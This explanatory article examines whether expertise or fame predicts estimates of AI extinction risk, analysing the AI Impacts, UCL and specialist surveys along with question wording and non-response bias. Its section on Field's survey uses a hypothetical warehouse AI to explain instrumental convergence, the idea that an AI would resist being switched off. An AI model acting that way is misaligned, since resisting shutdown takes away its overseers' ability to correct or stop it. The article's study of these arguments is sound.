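# Does expertise or public profile predict a person's view of AI extinction risk?

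## Terms, measures and the kinds of expert compared

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the probability that AI kills all or nearly all humans. The concern is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. People who take the risk seriously fear that such systems could pursue their own aims and that nobody could stop them, or that someone could use them to make weapons. Others dismiss the risk, and tend to see AI as a tool its makers will keep under control. In May 2023 many of the field's best-known scientists signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers, executives and policymakers now state their own probabilities in public.

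Those probabilities differ enormously. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Yampolskiy estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. LeCun considers the chance effectively zero, and the post Field cites for his view gives a figure below 1%. Both men have doctorates in computer science and long publication records. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) places two other prominent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, at about 50%. Estimates vary just as widely among researchers unknown to the public. In a large survey of AI researchers, answers to one question ran from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

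Whether expertise or public profile predicts a person's AI risk estimate depends on what the estimate measures, who qualifies as an expert, and how accurate a guess must be to count as a prediction.

### What the probabilities measure

Even extinction has no single threshold. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters spent several months estimating the chances of various disasters. The tournament defined AI extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000.

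An existential catastrophe is broader than extinction. It also includes any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as irreversible collapse or disempowerment. A world that machines govern permanently, where billions of people live comfortably but have no say, would qualify. Some surveys combine the two in one question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who answered 10% may have been thinking of disempowerment with very few deaths.

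The forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of people die within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. Other writers use a much lower threshold. *Extinction of the human species* cites a proposal to count any disaster that kills 10 million people or causes 10 trillion dollars in damage. That death toll is about one eightieth of the forecasting studies' threshold.

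P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. People often state it without defining "doom" or giving a date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom).

An invented respondent shows how much this matters. Maria thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives by 2100. If it does, she gives a 5% chance that it soon kills everyone, a 15% chance that AI systems take permanent control but leave people alive, and a 10% chance of a disaster that kills a fifth of humanity within five years, after which the survivors recover. She gives the remaining 70% to outcomes with no catastrophe. Without AGI, she sees no danger of this kind.

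| Question put to Maria | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 60% × 5% | 3% |
| Global catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 60% × (5% + 10%) | 9% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 60% × (5% + 15%) | 12% |
| P(doom), which she takes to mean existential catastrophe if AGI arrives | 5% + 15% | 20% |

Maria's beliefs are the same in every row. If a journalist compared her 20% with the 3% of a colleague who shared all her beliefs, the two would seem to disagree by a factor of almost seven. The table also shows that an existential catastrophe need not be a global one. A bloodless takeover counts only as existential, while a terrible disaster followed by recovery counts only as global.

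Experts' forecasts depend on the outcome, date and conditions in the question. Rose Hadshar's account of the tournament, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives median forecasts from about 30 AI experts: 0.02% for extinction from AI by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, and 12% for a global catastrophe by 2100. A writer could accurately quote either 0.02% or 12% as "what AI experts think". Among the experts who also answered a survey after the tournament, the median tournament forecast for extinction by 2100 was 2%. When the survey asked them to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, their median was 6%. The survey question left extinction undefined, so part of that rise may come from the wording.

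### What an expert could know

For AI to kill everyone, someone has to build a capable enough system, and that system has to act against its makers' wishes or serve a person who wants mass death. It also needs a means of killing people everywhere, and governments and companies have to fail to stop it. The tournament's forecasters argued over each of these steps. In Hadshar's summary, they disagree about whether larger models will keep improving, and about engineered diseases, attacks on supply chains, regulation, and whether an AI would hunt down people in remote places.

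No single profession covers all of that. Technical researchers, who publish or work in machine learning, know how AI systems learn and where they fail. AI safety specialists, whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI, know the arguments about loss of control and the attempts to answer them. Superforecasters, who have forecast short-term questions very accurately in forecasting tournaments, are skilled at weighing evidence and turning it into probabilities. People who make policy know how governments behave under pressure. A biologist can judge whether a pathogen could reach everyone, and an economist can judge how quickly firms would hand decisions to machines.

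The categories of expert overlap. Christiano, for example, led the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models (making them do what people intend) and later joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. A survey that lets him choose only one category would leave out much of his expertise.

Skill in one of these areas does not automatically carry over to another. Field argues that expertise in developing AI is not expertise in AI safety, and quotes Yampolskiy's comparison with software developers, who are not necessarily experts in cybersecurity. Yampolskiy has a side in this dispute, but the point also applies in reverse, since someone who knows the arguments about runaway AI well may know little about how real systems fail. Grace and colleagues describe their own respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide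 to the truth.

Forecasting skill can be measured. The usual method counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecaster's stated probability, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. One day's score is little evidence of skill, but over several hundred days good forecasters average noticeably lower scores than bad ones.

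There is no such series for human extinction. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives to 2100, a person who put the risk at 1% will have given survival a 99% chance, and a person who put it at 10% will have given it 90%. Those chances differ by a factor of only 1.1, which is almost no evidence that the first person is the better forecaster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the general difficulty as slow feedback on accuracy and a shortage of good proxies for long-run outcomes. As a partial remedy, they suggest scoring forecasters on how well they predict the forecasts of other skilled people, and the tournament used this method for its long-range questions. The method can show who understands current opinion, but Hadshar reports too little evidence to say whether those people are also more accurate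 about distant events. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed paper on the tournament, also acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

No group has a track record of predicting extinctions, so an "expert" on AI extinction risk is someone who knows a lot about one subject relevant to the question.

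Public profile, as distinct from expertise, is how widely a person is known, measured by citations, awards, media appearances or audience. These measures can disagree, since a podcast host with millions of listeners may have published nothing. Citations and scientific prizes mostly go to research that other researchers found useful, which in machine learning has usually meant making systems work better. A large audience may reflect skill at arguing, or simply a job in broadcasting. A safety researcher with thirty papers and no interviews may understand the arguments about extinction risk better than a Nobel laureate does.

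### Predicting a view from a group

Expertise predicts a person's view if knowing which group they belong to helps us guess their answer more accurately. Most reporting covers only the gap between two groups' medians (the middle answers when each group's answers are put in order). That gap needs to be compared with the spread of answers within each group.

Suppose that nine engineers and nine economists estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, in percent:

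- Engineers: 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 12, 25, 40, 80
- Economists: 1, 1, 6, 8, 10, 15, 30, 60, 90

Knowing a person's profession barely helps to predict their answer here, even though the economists' median of 10% is twice the engineers' 5%. If one engineer and one economist are picked at random, the economist gives the higher number in 47 of the 81 possible pairs, or 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Guessing 9% for everybody, the median of all eighteen, misses by 18.4 percentage points on average. Guessing 5% for engineers and 10% for economists misses by 18.2.

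The scale affects this result. Errors measured in percentage points depend mainly on the people who gave high answers. Among people who answer below 5%, answers of 0.1% and 3% differ by only 2.9 percentage points but by a factor of thirty, and the ratio may matter more to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

Some groups differ much more than others. In Field's survey, respondents rated on a five-point scale whether people overstate catastrophic risks. AI safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 points, while academics and industry staff differed by 0.3. The overall standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, was 1.19. Views within a group can also vary widely, even on a narrower question than extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated how likely AI was to solve a Millennium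 Prize Problem, one of a famous set of hard problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave 81%, and another quarter gave 30%.

The choice of average also matters. On the question about extinction or disempowerment quoted above, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the AI researchers' median as 5% and their mean as 16.2%, from 1,321 answers. The mean is higher because answers can be at most 5 points below the median but up to 95 points above it, so the few very high answers raise the mean without changing the median. If 85% of a sample answered 5% and the other 15% answered 80%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.25%, almost exactly the survey's result, though the real answers were certainly more varied.

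The median describes the typical respondent, so it is better for comparing what members of different groups usually believe. The mean reflects the views of a very alarmed minority, which the median discards. Some analysts use a geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together and takes a root, because it treats a tenfold difference the same way at 0.1% as at 1%. But a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, leaves zeros out of its geometric means. For the nine engineers, the median is 5%, the geometric mean without the zero is about 10%, and the ordinary mean is 19%.

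### Misleading links, and the question of who is right

A real gap between groups can have little to do with expertise. A confound is a third factor that produces or distorts the link between expertise and opinion. For example, a student's belief that AGI is close might lead them both to choose a career in AI safety and to give a high estimate of extinction risk, in which case the career did not cause the estimate. A selection effect arises when who gets observed depends on something related to their views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard University whose median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the researchers. People who spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction are unlikely to be typical of other people. The audience also chose among bands, answered a slightly different question, and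 answered more than two years after the researchers, which further weakens the comparison. Non-response bias is the selection effect that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who ignore it. Published lists of famous people's estimates are also filtered. *The Economics of p(doom)* took the estimates in its table of scenarios from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems.

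Even a strong, unconfounded link between expertise or public profile and a person's view would help only to predict the view, not to judge whether it is right. Nationality predicts quite well which team a football supporter expects to win the World Cup, but nobody would use it to forecast the final. Similarly, if safety specialists give higher estimates than superforecasters, that doesn't show which group is nearer the truth. The gap could come from shared knowledge, shared reading or like-minded friends. Expertise begins to bear on who is right when a disagreement depends on something the expert knows. If two people differ only over whether an engineered disease could reach every inhabited island, the opinion of a specialist in epidemics should influence both of them. It is much less clear whom they should ask if they differ over whether machines will ever have goals of their own.

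## Machine-learning researchers: what the large surveys found

Most of the evidence on how machine-learning researchers view extinction risk comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the latest round, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed a larger sample in the summer of 2024, and only about one researcher in thirty named existential risk as their greatest worry. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can give such an outcome a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

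### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts selects researchers by recent publication at leading venues, not by reputation, and emails them individually. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the previous year's authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. One recent paper is enough for an invitation, so the sample can include doctoral students as well as professors. The first three surveys had 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth.

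In 2023 almost everyone who took the survey answered two questions that mentioned extinction. For one, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Human extinction was the example given of an extremely bad outcome.

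Each respondent received one of three versions of the other question at random. The general version, quoted earlier, was about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances. The second was about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The third was the general version with a time limit of a hundred years. None of the questions is about extinction alone, and only the last has a time limit.

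| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Almost two thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. So we can't tell from a researcher's optimism about AI whether they dismiss the risk of extinction.

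### What changed by 2024

The current figures come from the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the main results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. On the general version of the extinction question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

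The median on the general question had doubled in a little over a year, but opinion had moved much less. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When the three versions of the 2023 question are pooled, 46.5% of researchers answered 10% or above, an increase of less than five percentage points. The median can change sharply because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. It can be 5% when slightly under half of a group says 10% or more, and it jumps to 10% when that share passes one half.

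Between 2022 and 2023, researchers as a group came to expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming more pessimistic about its results. The date by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years closer, from 2060 to 2047. On the question about long-run outcomes, the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%, the same figure that *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported for 2016. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Part of the change could come from the wider range of venues, although Grace and colleagues found that authors from the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the full 2023 sample.

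Support for safety research rose more clearly. In 2016, 49% of respondents thought society should give it more priority. The figure was 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, and Portfolio reports 72% for 2024. A researcher can want more work on safety without changing their estimate of extinction risk, since it might also prevent smaller harms.

The answers in the fourth survey were almost two years old by October 2026. When asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of researchers chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted, but the newer survey is weak evidence of how much because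 it asked a different question.

### How far wording moves the answers

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of its extinction question, so the groups answering each version should differ only by chance. Any difference between their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording.

Adding the hundred-year limit in 2023 lowered the share giving at least 10% from 47% to 41%, as expected, since a disaster within a century is less likely than one at any time. The version about losing control had a median of 10%, against 5% for the general version, even though extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, which could also happen in other ways (a government could use AI to design a weapon, for example). Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, and psychologists have often found that people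 judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. The difference could also be due to chance. The shares giving at least 10% differed by only four points, but the medians differed because one share was again below half and the other above it.

Respondents gave lower figures when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes. The mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the general extinction question. One would expect the first figure to be higher, because the five-outcome question assumes that very powerful AI gets built. The format may explain the difference, since someone who would casually answer 30% to a single question has to take those points from the other four outcomes and may settle on less.

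Wording had far larger effects on predictions of when AI will match people. In 2023, some respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and others gave probabilities for fixed years. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. The date was 2047 when the question was about automating every task and 2116 when it was about automating every occupation, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey, with dates of 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it, and they count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

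Answers to the three extinction questions agree much better, but the questions are also more alike, with the same probability format and the same description of the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tougher test by asking college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. Those who saw example odds of other rare events gave far lower estimates, and the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 5% and one in twenty million. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might apply to AI researchers, though the researchers' knowledge of the subject and training with numbers may protect them. Grace and colleagues also point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, which would be unexpected if unfamiliarity with small probabilities were inflating the answers.

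Other teams have surveyed similar populations and got results that sound more or less alarming, depending on the question. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked authors from NeurIPS and ICML about the same five long-run outcomes, and the median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%. In 2022 another team asked language-technology researchers whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 participants, 36% agreed. They could agree without having any particular probability in mind, so that 36% cannot be compared with the share of AI Impacts respondents who gave at least 10%.

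### Differences between researchers

Machine-learning researchers all work on the same technology, so comparing them shows whether views of the risk vary with seniority, employer or education. AI Impacts has compared the views of several such groups, some on extinction and some mainly on the timing of AI.

In the 2023 survey, respondents' seniority had little effect on the probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes. Seniority is a rough guide to standing in the field, so this is some evidence that eminent researchers are not generally calmer or more alarmed than junior ones. The survey can't show whether this holds for the few researchers whom journalists quote regularly, because they would make up a tiny part of any sample this size.

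Region mattered more, at least for timing. In the first three surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's replies to critics about the survey's methods, the Asian-educated group also had a higher median for extinction or disempowerment, but the statistical significance that Grace and colleagues report is for the difference in dates.

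AI Impacts also compared researchers in industry with those in universities, and every group had a median extinction estimate of at least 5%. One group's median could still be 5% and another's 10%, but the 2024 results showed that a gap of that size can reflect a shift of only a few points in the underlying answers. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who are among the people closest to the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. Those employees may also not feel free to give their real opinion.

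Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, than men did. Authors from the four venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 answered much like those from the original two.

The survey also asked how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the highest option, which described the subject as a particular interest. Those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. But among people who had given the social effects little or very little thought, the median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Both findings can be true because the higher answers in a group can rise a good deal without changing its median. General thought about the subject also differs from knowledge of the specific concepts that AI safety specialists use.

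None of these characteristics would help much in guessing one person's answer. Most groups that AI Impacts compared had median estimates of 5% or a little more, while individual estimates covered the whole scale.

### Objections to the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey, objecting that many of the questions came from the viewpoint of people who already worry about existential risk. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at UCL make a similar complaint in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and they argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and conceals how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

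AI Impacts replies that critics have misunderstood what the survey contained. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned even as an example, and the direct question about extinction came at the end. Grace thinks the guesses are worth having, even if they are unreliable, because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried, and because governments deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology already rely on somebody's guess. These are good reasons to ask the question, but they give no reason to trust the difference between an answer of 5% and one of 10%.

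The funding is another ground for suspicion. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, paid for the research. Grace answers that such funding has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please a particular donor, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. Readers have to take her word that funding was easy to find, but they don't need to rely on it. Grace and colleagues registered their 2023 analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised answers, so a sceptic can recalculate the results.

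The published data don't show what people who ignored the invitation think. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, and the replies in 2024 amounted to only 10% of the addresses. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. AI Impacts' rates are reasonably good by that standard, but its samples could still be biased if people's opinions affect whether they reply.

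On the general extinction question in 2023, 47% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher. Fifteen of every hundred researchers invited answered the survey, and at that rate about seven of the fifteen would give 10% or higher. The share among all the researchers invited depends on the views of the 85% who did not respond.

| Assumption about the 85 who did not answer | Share of all 100 who would give at least 10% |
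|---|---|
| They have the same views as the 15 who answered | 47% |
| A tenth of them stayed away because they dismiss the risk, and the others have the same views as the 15 | 43% |
| Researchers who would give at least 10% were twice as likely to answer as the others | 31% |
| None of them would give at least 10% | 7% |
| All of them would give at least 10% | 92% |

To see where the 31% comes from, suppose that 31 of the hundred researchers would put the risk at 10% or more, and that 23% of them respond, or about seven people. The other 69 respond at half that rate, which adds about eight. The survey then shows seven out of fifteen, or 47%, although the true share is 31%.

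The extremes of 7% and 92% are mathematically possible but unrealistic. The 43% row uses a figure from Grace, who mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents declined because of their opinions. She thinks even that is too high. Dietterich would belong to this group. If such people are as rare as she believes, counting them lowers the total by at most four points, and a third or more of researchers would still give a chance of at least 10%.

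A milder bias could also change the headline median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If these people were 1.4 times as likely as others to answer the survey, their true share would be about half, and any stronger bias would push the median below 5%. Response rates can differ that much between groups. In 2023, for example, women responded at about 66% of the overall rate.

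### Checks for non-response bias

AI Impacts has tried to prevent such a bias and to measure it. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". After a trial in which payment clearly raised the response rate, the team offered everyone $50, which should attract people with no special interest in the subject. Invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates, so recognising an organisation connected with AI safety probably didn't lead many people to respond.

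Few people left the 2023 survey after seeing its questions. Of the 3,270 who opened it, 492 answered nothing, but they could have seen only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Among those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. AI Impacts calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions had been among the least worried. The evidence against dropout bias is weaker for 2022, when only 536 of the 738 respondents finished.

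Women and researchers with a first degree from Asia were underrepresented among those who replied, but this had little effect on the results. Women made up only about one in ten of the researchers invited, so even if the share of women giving 10% or more were twenty points lower than that of men, correcting for their lower response rate would reduce the overall share by less than a point. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average and gave higher extinction estimates, so the survey slightly understated researchers' concern.

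Grace relies most on the respondents who had barely thought about the subject. Concern about AI is very unlikely to have persuaded them to spend 15 minutes on a survey, yet their median was also 5%. This is strong evidence that the headline figure was not produced by people already worried about AI. But comparing respondents with each other cannot show how many sceptics didn't reply. Someone who thinks all predictions about future AI are silly might delete the email, however vague its subject line.

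*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, so worried researchers are not necessarily over-represented. This could bias the results either way, since a person who expects AI to become very powerful may expect great benefits, great dangers or both.

### What researchers worry about most

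For the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues collected the names of people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint repository between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited a random 99,516 of them to take part. The survey ran in English only, from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and respondents were not paid. The team analysed 4,260 responses. Their list included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, so the sample covers a wider range of expertise than the AI Impacts sample.

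The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues also has a lower response rate than AI Impacts' 2024 survey, though published figures differ. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started their survey, while AI Impacts gives 4%, which matches the number analysed. AI Impacts' 2024 survey had a response rate of 8% on its stricter count, which divides the responses analysed by the addresses contacted. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who want to answer such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

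One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 non-blank answers and sorted them into about fifty categories, with up to three for each answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and the effect on jobs with 7.1%. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, and alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems act as people intend, for 4.0%. Several other categories overlap with these two, but even with advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment included, the total is at most 12%, since some answers fall into more than one category.

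O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people will use it. The answers show that extinction is rarely the first thing researchers think of, but not that they consider it improbable, because the survey had no question about how likely it was.

Naming a greatest worry is different from estimating a probability. A researcher who puts extinction from AI at 5% may well name misinformation as her greatest worry, because she already sees it every day and is almost certain that AI will spread convincing lies widely during the next election. The survey question also didn't record second choices, so extinction would have scored zero if all 3,718 people had considered it their second-greatest worry.

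The AI Impacts surveys show the same pattern within a single sample. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 83% of respondents thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% and 43% thought so of scenarios in which a powerful AI had the wrong goals or caused a catastrophe. The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment in the same survey was 10%. In 2023, more than half of those who answered a question about other people's fears attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers evidently assign the risk a probability that would alarm most people, but think that the public worries for the wrong reasons.

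The two results are still in some tension. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. If researchers took their own estimates literally, more of them might name extinction first. Some may imagine it as centuries away, since the general version of the AI Impacts question has no deadline, and others may have been thinking of disempowerment. Or 5% may just be the number people give for something they think is unlikely but can't rule out. The UCL answers make this last explanation more plausible but can't confirm it.

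Company researchers were more likely than university researchers to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as what they feared most, and less likely to name harm to the environment (0% against 2%). They were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report a sector difference on existential risk, so the survey gives little sign that company researchers fear extinction more or less than academics do.

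Beliefs about AGI made more difference. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and the rest took neither side. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2% and 10%, respectively. The relative difference on existential risk is large, but it would rarely help predict a particular person's main worry, because about 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable named something else. The survey also cannot show that expecting AGI causes the worry. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

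## AI safety specialists and familiarity with the arguments

People who work on AI risk give higher estimates of extinction risk than most machine-learning researchers do, and they know the arguments for the danger much better. This is weak evidence that learning the arguments makes people worry, because people who already worry are the most likely to study the subject and take jobs in it.

### What the specialists estimate

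In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of groups that work on existential risk, surveyed its upcoming attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full set from 5% to 95%.

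The lowest answer at the Summit was the same as the median that AI Impacts found among machine-learning researchers in 2023. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) found that a quarter of researchers gave an extremely bad long-run outcome a 0% chance. So knowing that a person attended the Summit tells us a good deal about their view, far more than knowing a machine-learning researcher's seniority or employer, though attendees' views still ranged widely.

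The 25% is not an estimate of extinction from AI. The question didn't mention AI, and at least one respondent was thinking of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The figure also depends on who was invited. Some specialists objected that the guest list favoured one cluster of like-minded organisations. People who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, usually call their field AI ethics and would be unlikely to attend.

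Older surveys show how much the results depend on which specialists answer. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger surveyed people who worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind and several smaller organisations. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley known for its very pessimistic view of advanced AI. According to AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys*, a list of such polls, he invited about 117 people and 44 replied. A second survey from the same year went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. It was mainly meant to find out which disaster scenarios they thought most likely, but it also included a question about the overall probability.

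| Survey | What respondents estimated | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | The future turns out drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted | 44 | 30% | 40% |
| Safety and governance researchers, 2021 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 75 | 10% | 23% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |

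The two surveys from 2021 drew on overlapping organisations, but the median in Bensinger's survey was three times the median in the second. The second survey's question was broader in one respect, since it included deliberate misuse of AI, so one would expect it to produce the higher figure. The difference may be partly due to who replied. Of the people who named an employer, 5 out of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 out of 43 in the second. The MIRI staff averaged 80% and the OpenAI staff 21%. The second survey's format may also have contributed, because it offered a list of answers with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers look normal.

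Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically worse. Only 11 of the 19 who fitted that description did. The second survey's median of 10% was only twice the figure machine-learning researchers gave AI Impacts a year later, so the gap between specialists and other researchers can be fairly small.

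### Field's survey of what experts know

None of these surveys measured what respondents knew. Field's 2025 survey tested whether experts who dismiss the risk are familiar with the arguments for it. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his own LinkedIn contacts. He also wrote to safety researchers who had taken part in ERA:AI, a fellowship programme in Cambridge. In all, 111 people answered, a response rate of about 10%.

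Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four came from ordinary machine learning, ranging from the very basic ("machine learning algorithms") to the specialised ("Markov random fields"). Of the four that came from AI safety, one was the alignment problem. The others were:

- scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people;
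- instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same subgoals, such as staying switched on;
- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

Instrumental convergence is the most important idea in the argument about extinction. A system told to run a warehouse can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. If the idea is correct, a machine could be dangerous without malice or any unusual goal.

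In Field's survey, 63% of experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract says that 21% "had heard of" the term, which understates how many had.) The alignment problem was better known, with 47% knowing it well or fairly well, while only 8% knew coherent extrapolated volition that well. Unfamiliarity with technical terms wasn't limited to safety, since 43% of the same experts had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine learning theory.

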